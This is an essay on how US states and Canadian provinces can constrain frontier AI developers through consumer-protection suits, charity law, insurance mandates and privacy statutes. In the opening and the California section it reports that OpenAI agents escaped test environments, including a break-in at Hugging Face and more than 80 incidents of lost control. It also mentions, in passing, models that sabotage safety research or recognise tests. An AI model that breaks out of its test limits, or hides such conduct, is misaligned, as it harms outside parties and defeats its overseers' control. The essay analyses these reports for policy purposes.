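On 3 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any notes that its agents had left for later versions of themselves. If OpenAI destroyed any of these documents, a court could penalise it in a later case. The signatories also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it ran such tests safely, but this was only a request because no judge had ordered it.

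### Eight states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* summarises their shared theory that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing and let harm to minors spread. Nebraska's attorney general accuses the company of violating two general consumer statutes and a newer one on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

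Zweifel-Keegan sorts the claims in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* into five groups. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight
- hid its use of flattery and a humanlike manner to make users dependent
- designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
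- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The claim about test environments is the most relevant to alignment. It makes an agent's escape from an internal test a consumer protection matter, because OpenAI was assuring the public of its safety at the same time. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with relaxed restrictions is poor evidence about the product its customers use. A court might well accept that argument unless Arizona can point to a public statement about the tests.

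The states want civil penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). That restriction would directly address misalignment inside the developer, but nobody has a reliable way to demonstrate alignment, so it would amount to an indefinite ban. A judge in a deception case is more likely to order accurate statements and perhaps safer tests, because an injunction should fit the violation the state has proved.

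OpenAI replied that it already had protections for children and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The eight suits were still pending in mid-November.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

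Other forms of oversight had revealed less. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to Mission Local, outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. A subpoena does not require the company's consent or an incident that meets a reporting threshold.

California has clear jurisdiction over OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and sells to Californians. Attorney General Bonta's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making deceptive safety promises. It also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community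 shares. If a court finds a nuisance, it can order the company to remove the danger.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies must pay to remove old lead paint from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the marketing of lawful products. OpenAI's test was closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a dangerous activity that affects a neighbour's land. Bonta may have more trouble showing the danger is public, since the suit centres on an intrusion into one company's systems. He argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes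 after the Hugging Face hack*). The company told Boone that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company that PPC Land reports is worth over $850 billion. If the court instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the penalty would be $5 billion.

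California judges have considerable discretion over how to count violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for pelvic mesh implants as violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order requiring those changes would do more for safety than a small penalty.

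### When a safety promise becomes enforceable

A published safety policy usually isn't a contract with the public, but a state can enforce it through deception law if the company presents it as fact, the claim is false, and the claim matters to customers. A broken promise isn't enough by itself, because a company can make a promise honestly and later be unable to keep it. The state has a better case if the company never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after breaking it.

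Vague promises are hard to enforce. Florida's complaint begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and a footnote that reads "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. OpenAI can argue that its safety claim is puffery, the general praise that courts expect consumers to discount.

Florida has a more specific promise to cite. It alleges that OpenAI put 1 to 2 percent of its computing power towards safety instead of the 20 percent it had promised, The Decoder reports. A court can check a number more easily than a slogan, but this one is still open to argument because OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The company has grown so much since that a much smaller share of its current total might satisfy the pledge.

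A developer might also argue that a safety policy isn't advertising, because it describes how the company works rather than what the product does. Nike made a similar argument after an activist sued the company over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations can count as commercial speech when it makes them to promote sales. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. In California, at least, a developer that advertises its careful testing would have trouble arguing that consumer law doesn't apply.

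Deception law is harder to use against firms that promise and disclose little. California's case is helped by the gap between the 80 incidents and the 27 disclosed, because a partial account can mislead people. A rival that had 80 incidents, disclosed none and never claimed to be careful would be harder to sue for deception. Company lawyers may therefore recommend vaguer policies and fewer disclosures. A state could still argue that the rival's practices were unfair, or that it hid a danger customers needed to know about, but the state would have to prove more. Deception law therefore works better alongside a statute that requires developers to publish their safety policies, as SB 53 does for large developers.

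### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had another source of authority over OpenAI because it began in 2015 as a charity. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Members of the public usually can't sue to enforce that purpose, so attorneys general do it for them. Delaware had authority because OpenAI incorporated there, and California because the charity operated and held assets there.

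In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October, both allowed a revised restructuring, Delaware through a statement of no objection and California through a memorandum of understanding. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public mission as well as profits. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits, according to PPC Land. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company.

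The main terms were:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Stopping a release | The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds |
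| Independence | The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it, and within a year a second Foundation director must also be off that board |
| State oversight | The company must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance |

Both offices kept their power to go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms or the Foundation strays from its mission.

Critics thought the terms were weak. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the groups that later sued to freeze new models, called the nonprofit's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation could overrule the company only if those directors overruled themselves.

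That criticism is largely right, but the rule on safety decisions does give directors who delay a profitable model a good defence if shareholders sue. The July 2026 test was a harder case for these terms than a product release. The safety committee could have demanded better isolation, but only if it knew enough about the test. Boone and Xinhua say California's suit is about deception and nuisance rather than a breach of the 2025 terms, so it may not show how enforceable those terms are. Charity law gives states no similar power over Google, Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controls them.

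### What Meta and the tobacco companies agreed to

In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over harm to young people, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company settled with nearly every state in August 2026. Levy puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives $16.7 billion. The case took nearly three years, and a developer could replace its models several times in that period. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but only if the state shows that it is likely to win or that waiting would be dangerous.

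The settlement's child safety measures bind only Meta. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. This is in Meta's interest, since a company that accepts such safeguards alone may lose users to rivals. A safety settlement with OpenAI alone could create the same problem by slowing its testing while other developers carried on as before.

Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994 to recover what its Medicaid programme had spent on smokers' illnesses, and most other states followed. In 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest makers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The makers stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising and had to make internal documents public. States then passed laws requiring makers that hadn't joined the settlement to put money into escrow accounts, to keep them from undercutting the makers that had joined.

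States could copy the tobacco settlement by settling with the largest AI developers on testing and incident reports, then passing statutes that impose similar costs on the rest. The states would have a weaker case for damages, though, because a misaligned model inside a company doesn't by itself cost them money, whereas smoking had cost them billions in medical bills.

Canadian provinces can also coordinate. In 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a British Columbia law that lets the province sue opioid companies on behalf of other Canadian governments. That law could be a model for suits against AI developers such as OpenAI, which British Columbia sued in September 2026.

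### Elections and expertise

Far fewer states have joined the suits against OpenAI than joined the Meta litigation. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as are all 15 who signed the August letter, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Bonta and Arizona's Kris Mayes, both Democrats, are also concerned about OpenAI, but the two parties have mostly acted separately. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and a successor can drop a case, settle it cheaply or stop checking whether a company obeys an old settlement.

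Attorneys general also employ many more litigators than people who could judge whether a test environment is secure. The August letter relied on press reports and Hugging Face's own account of the break-in. Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence behind the October suits as a limited, shared set that includes chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Sharing experts would help, since eight states could use the same analysis of a model. Enforcing an order about AI testing would still require technical work for years after the lawyers had finished. A settlement could require the developer to pay for an independent monitor, provided that the state chooses the monitor and receives the reports directly.

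## Insurance requirements and insurance regulation

An insurer that covers an AI company loses money when the company's system hurts someone, so it has a financial reason to check the company's precautions. States can use this incentive through two powers. A legislature can require companies to carry insurance, as nearly every state requires of drivers. An insurance commissioner, who regulates a state's insurers, can influence what they sell.

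Commissioners license insurers, check that they can pay claims and often review the wording of standard policies. They have much less say over the cover a frontier developer would buy. Companies with unusual risks often use "surplus lines" insurers, which mostly don't need the state to approve their policy wording, or insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. Commissioners therefore have the most influence over the policies of ordinary businesses that use AI.

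### What the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects

In 1944 the US Supreme Court held that insurance is interstate commerce, which put the states' authority over it in doubt. Congress restored that authority a year later with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Federal statutes usually preempt conflicting state laws, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) explains that under the Act, a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" prevails unless the federal statute "specifically relates to" insurance. Such a law is also exempt from the dormant Commerce Clause but still subject to other constitutional limits, including equal protection, which the Justice Department invoked against Colorado's AI law.

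If Congress barred states from regulating AI without mentioning insurance, a state insurance commissioner could probably still stop insurers from excluding AI losses, because a ban on such exclusions governs what an insurer owes its policyholders. In *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) opposes any federal preemption that would weaken the McCarran-Ferguson Act. NAIC has also argued that a general AI moratorium could be challenged in court under the Act.

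A law requiring a developer to buy insurance would be easier to preempt. The Supreme Court has read the McCarran-Ferguson Act as mainly concerning the relationship between insurers and policyholders, whereas a mandate regulates the developer. In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Court protected the parts of an Ohio insurance law that served policyholders and let federal law displace the rest. A court could similarly keep a state's rules on what an AI insurance policy must contain but strike down the duty to buy one.

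The June 2026 draft bill would probably treat a duty to insure before training a model as regulating development, but not a duty to insure before selling access to it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list insurance among its three subjects, so a state insurance mandate might survive it. States would lose the power to impose new audit duties, but an insurer could still require an audit as a term of its policy. Congress could also remove the McCarran-Ferguson protection by naming insurance in a statute.

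Canadian provinces can regulate insurance without relying on a federal statute. Since 1881, courts have treated insurance contracts as a matter of property and civil rights, which falls under provincial jurisdiction, so Parliament can't take the subject over simply by legislating.

### How compulsory cover could make a company safer

A company can meet California's $5 million requirement for testing autonomous vehicles with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's guarantee) or proof that it can insure itself. If it buys a policy, the insurer needs information about past losses at every step:

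| What the insurer does | What it needs to know | Robotaxis | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | How often similar systems cause losses, and how large | Crash reports and miles driven | Few known incidents, many unreported |
| Sets the price and conditions | Which precautions reduce losses | Comparisons between fleets and software versions | Little evidence about any safeguard |
| Monitors the company | Which warning signs precede a loss | Near misses and hard braking | Tests that a model may recognise |
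| Pays claims | The largest plausible loss | Usually a few injured people | Possibly thousands of customers at once |

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and causes one injury claim per million miles, at an average of $100,000 per claim. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If better software halves the number of claims, the insurer can cut the premium by about $500,000, so the fleet's operator gains from any improvement that costs less than that. Within a few years the insurer will have dozens of claims to check its prices against.

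Insurers have no record of past losses from which to price cover for catastrophes at frontier developers. If developers have operated for a combined 100 years without a catastrophe, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one at a given developer is below about 3%. The expected cost of $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $30 million a year. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think that insurers may be able to model driverless car crashes but will struggle with chatbots and agents, whose harms are more varied and harder to observe.

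California's rule lets a rich company insure itself, so it doesn't guarantee that an insurer will scrutinize the company. The required $5 million also doesn't grow with the fleet, so for 4,000 cars it comes to $1,250 per car. The rule mainly keeps companies off the roads if they couldn't pay for a serious crash. A state that wanted insurers to inspect AI developers would have to require a policy from an independent insurer.

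A state or province that required developers to carry insurance would also have to decide when the duty begins. If it began when a developer first let an agent act on the live internet, an insurer covering a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have good reason to ask how the developer isolates its tests. The insurer would have less reason to look for a model that quietly sabotages safety research, because it pays nothing until someone outside the company makes a claim. Most liability policies also last a year, and misalignment could take longer to cause harm.

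### When a mandate changes incentives

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million accident, which it could prevent by spending $60,000 a year on a precaution. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $40,000 a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

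The state now requires $5 million of coverage. Without the precaution, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. If the insurer can check for the precaution and set its price accordingly, the start-up saves $100,000 in premiums by spending $60,000. If the insurer can't check and charges every customer the same, the precaution saves the start-up nothing, so it has less reason to take it than it did without insurance, when its own $2 million was at stake. Economists call this moral hazard. The victims are still better off than they were without insurance, because the insurer can pay them.

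Requiring a developer with $50 billion in assets to carry $1 billion of insurance changes very little. The developer can already pay for any accident up to $50 billion, so it already has a reason to prevent one. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the developer's own expected loss is $5 million a year, and the insurer's $1 billion adds only $100,000 to that, or 2%. The only other effect is to give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer, and a state could get an inspection more directly by requiring an audit.

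*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* also finds that compulsory insurance improves incentives for labs with little capital. State frontier AI laws often exempt these labs from their main duties. They are also the least able to afford a high premium, and if no insurer will sell them a policy, a mandate effectively bans them from the activity it covers.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

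Most business policies didn't mention AI until recently, so they covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code. That definition would include most chatbots and agents.

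The exclusions spread quickly. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that by 31 July insurers' filings accounted for 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force, and that only Minnesota had none. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the job. Some insurers' exclusions are even broader. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes one from W.R. Berkley for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose its cover if someone suing it wrongly alleges that AI was involved.

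State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites a report by The Information. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

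Commissioners could reject exclusions that apply on the basis of an allegation alone, or require insurers to state plainly whether each policy covers AI. CSIS wants the NAIC to coordinate both steps. Brundage and colleagues ask national governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests, but in the US that decision belongs mostly to the states.

Forcing insurers to offer AI cover would be riskier. California has required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since the 1980s. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, insurers could not stop offering earthquake cover alone, so those with about 93% of the state's home insurance market stopped or restricted sales of new home policies.

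Some insurers sell AI cover, although the limits are low. CSIS reports that Armilla insures companies for up to $25 million against errors and underperformance by AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and requires customers to meet its safety standard for agents, which outside evaluators check every quarter. AIUC's arrangement comes closest to the supervision a state might hope for from an insurance mandate. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. California's SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from one incident as catastrophic, so OpenAI's policy would pay for less than a third of such damage.

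Insurance for AI agents may become harder to find. CSIS reports that Verisk, ISO's parent company, confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries that AI can't be insured to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but current coverage limits are far too low for a catastrophe.

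No state appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance. The enacted measures on AI developers and deployers that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed in August concern safety, transparency and independent verification.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a prominent case for relying on insurers. They argue that insurers often know more about risks than government agencies do, and that competition rewards insurers for using this knowledge. An insurer can charge careful customers less, demand precautions and refuse to cover reckless companies. Fire insurance fits this argument well. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS notes that most state and local governments now adopt its model codes or similar ones.

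Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to reduce the risks they insure. An insurer can make money from a dangerous industry as long as its premiums exceed its claims. If it pays for research into prevention, rival insurers can use the results. It also has no financial reason to prevent harm that its policy doesn't cover. This last point matters most for frontier AI, because an insurer with a $50 million policy limit loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $1 trillion disaster.

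Evidence from compulsory car insurance supports the sceptics. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used changes in state insurance laws between 1970 and 1998 to estimate that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. This estimate assumes that the laws affected deaths only through insurance, which is hard to verify. Moral hazard could be worse among AI companies, because car insurers have far better data than AI insurers and drivers risk their own lives by being careless.

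Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is poor. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, then set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Customers therefore had little financial reason to improve their security. Insurers also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. According to the credit rating agency Fitch, losses on standalone cyber policies rose to 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Insurers then doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers.

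Later evidence is more encouraging. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaire answers with their claims, and found that companies that had hardened their systems, for example by removing unnecessary software, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. These companies probably took other precautions too, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. Even so, insurers can learn which precautions to demand once they have enough claims. Learning this took more than 20 years in cyber insurance, and frontier models change every few months. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to require incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

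### Losses too large for ordinary insurance

Insurance works when only a few customers have losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that they total more than $20 million in a year is under 0.2%, so the insurer needs only about $10 million in reserve on top of its premiums.

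If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, a single fault could hurt them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It needs about $990 million in reserve. If investors want a 10% return on that money, the reserve costs $99 million a year, and premiums have to rise from about $11 million to $109 million. Few customers would pay ten times as much for the same expected benefit, so insurers set low limits or exclude the risk.

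The usual solution is to share the largest losses across an industry or with a government. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all of the roughly 95 reactors contribute to a second layer. Liability is capped at the total of the two layers, around $16 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, summarised by CSIS, suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

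A state that wanted to run such a pool would have to compel developers to join, define which disasters qualify and find the money to pay claims. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. If five of them backed a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster, and the one that caused it might already be bankrupt. A state could cap members' liability in return for joining, but it can't stop people from suing under another state's law. The pool would also have to charge risky developers more, or it would reproduce the moral hazard in the start-up example.

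California gained some experience of running an insurance pool when it created the California Earthquake Authority after home insurers pulled back in the 1990s. This publicly managed insurer can now pay about $20 billion in claims. If claims exceed what the authority has, it can pay policyholders only part of what they are owed. A similar fund could help if a faulty AI model cost Californian businesses a few billion dollars. It could not cover a $1 trillion disaster, which is about three times the state's annual budget.

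## Privacy laws and how state rules spread

Cyber insurance became popular partly because of a state law. In July 2003, California began requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their personal data, and the cost of sending those notices gave companies something to insure against. Every state has since passed a similar law. States have regulated national technology companies longer on privacy than in any other field, mainly by requiring disclosure, letting individuals sue, and, in California, having a specialised agency write rules.

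### Breach notification

Under a typical breach law, a company must notify people if an unauthorised person has obtained their names along with something like a driving licence or credit card number. Some states require notice only if the breach is likely to cause harm. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to notify them under California's law.

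Notices could reduce identity theft in two ways. Customers who receive one can cancel cards or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending more.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, because companies report more breaches once the law requires it, which makes breach counts a poor measure of whether the laws work. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a new law to changes over the same months in states without one. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

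That effect is modest, and an early draft that used data up to 2007 found only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The complaints are also an imperfect measure, since people who have received a notice may be more likely to spot a theft and report it, which would hide some of the benefit. Romanosky and colleagues checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted the laws sooner, which could have skewed the result, and found no such pattern.

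A later study by Aniket Kesari separated the laws by what they require. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, a basic duty to notify consumers had a small effect, but a duty to notify state regulators as well reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%, perhaps because people ignore warnings when they get too many, or because the extra warnings prompted more reports.

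The finding about regulators is the most useful for AI. A customer who receives a notice can do little about the company's security, but an agency can compare companies and investigate the worst ones. SB 53's reports of critical safety incidents also go to the state.

### The right to sue in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are greater, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*. Most claimants have lost no money, so the fixed sums make these cases worth bringing.

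The maximum bill for a negligent company is

people × violations per person × $1,000

In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The law firm Sandberg Phoenix (2024) gave the example of an employer whose 1,000 workers each scanned a fingerprint 490 times in a year. The employer could have owed $490 million, or $2.45 billion if it had been reckless. The court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left it to the legislature to address.

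The legislature did so in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person in the same way now commits a single violation, which cuts the employer's maximum damages to $1 million, or $5 million if it was reckless. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A company with millions of users can still face large damages.

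In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action brought under the act over software that recognised faces in users' photos. In November 2021 it shut the software down worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited public concern and unclear rules rather than Illinois in particular, but the settlement must have made the feature seem expensive to keep.

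### Clearview's national concession

Clearview AI collects photos from public websites and sells a search engine that identifies people by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued it under BIPA in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

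An Illinois court would have had trouble imposing the national ban without Clearview's agreement. Judge Hamilton explained in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a separate class action, that BIPA could not support a nationwide order there because only the Illinois residents had claims under it. The proposed settlement would have given each Illinois resident ten shares of the payout, each resident of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The appeals court threw it out in July 2026 because nobody had represented the people who would get one share.

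BIPA ended most private use of Clearview's national surveillance tool but left government use largely untouched outside Illinois, and the ban covering Illinois police expires in May 2027. Even so, BIPA has achieved more than most state laws have against a company based elsewhere.

### Texas and the attorney general

Texas passed a biometric consent law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle*. The state brought no case under the law until February 2022, when it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, three months after the company announced the end of its face recognition system. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. The Texas Attorney General called this the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained. One year's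 instalment, $280 million, is under 0.2% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Google agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. Forty states together had obtained $391.5 million from it in 2022 over location tracking. Google was winning in court when it settled with Texas, and said it had long since changed the policies at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025).

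The Texas settlements were larger than those in Illinois, but they came later and mostly punished past conduct. Private lawyers in Illinois had sued Facebook over its face recognition while the company was still using it. A private right to sue doesn't depend on one official's priorities, although it invites claims over violations that hurt nobody.

### California's privacy agency

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 to enforce the state's consumer privacy act and write detailed rules under it. Most states leave privacy enforcement to the attorney general. An agency can build technical staff and, unlike a court, doesn't have to wait for a complaint. In July 2026 the California agency began its first sector-wide audits, starting with ride-hailing, delivery and other gig platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural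 Audit*.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's fines have been small. Hertz agreed in November 2026 to pay $1.55 million and adjust its practices, according to the agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). That is about 0.02% of Hertz's annual revenue of roughly $9 billion. A Virginia data broker that registered late paid $36,400.

Rulemaking also takes years, which would be far too slow for frontier models. The California Privacy Protection Agency asked for comments on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits in February 2023 and adopted rules in July 2025. Companies must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and the smallest businesses have until April 2030 to certify their first security audits, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

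### How one state's rule becomes national practice

In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals posing as customers. Only California required such notices. People in other states wanted to know whether they were affected, and ChoicePoint soon notified roughly 110,000 more. Breach notification laws took effect in eight states that year and in 19 the next.

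State legislators often copy each other's laws. Romanosky and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Walker, who found in 1969 that lawmakers are wary of new kinds of law but find them hard to resist once enough other states have them. Laws spread quickly this way because legislators don't wait for evidence that they work. At least 36 states had breach laws in force by the end of 2007, before even the early draft that found a 2% effect had appeared.

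States also coordinate on purpose. Kohler describes a working group, convened by Connecticut senator James Maroney, of more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states. The group drafted a bill on algorithmic discrimination that stalled in Connecticut when the governor threatened a veto, but became the template for Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect, so other states could easily have copied rules that no company had ever had to follow.

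Privacy laws that cost companies less have spread to more states. Every state has adopted a breach notification law. At least 19 states have passed general consumer privacy laws since California did in 2018, by Kohler's count, and most of those laws cover automated decisions or profiling. Few legislatures have copied Illinois's broad right to sue over biometric data.

A company can also spread a state's rule without any other legislature acting. Suppose a product earns $30 million a year in one state. If a separate version for that state would cost $10 million a year and following the rule everywhere would cost $6 million, the company will follow it everywhere. Microsoft made this choice when it extended the main rights in California's privacy act to customers across the US. If the rule instead banned a profitable kind of advertising, following it everywhere might cost $200 million, and the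 company would build the separate version. California's size matters because few national companies can afford to leave a state where about one in nine Americans live.

### When companies withdraw instead

In a smaller state, the same product might earn only $5 million. Both ways of complying would cost more than that, so the company would leave. The risk of having to pay damages makes leaving more likely, especially if the company isn't sure how to comply.

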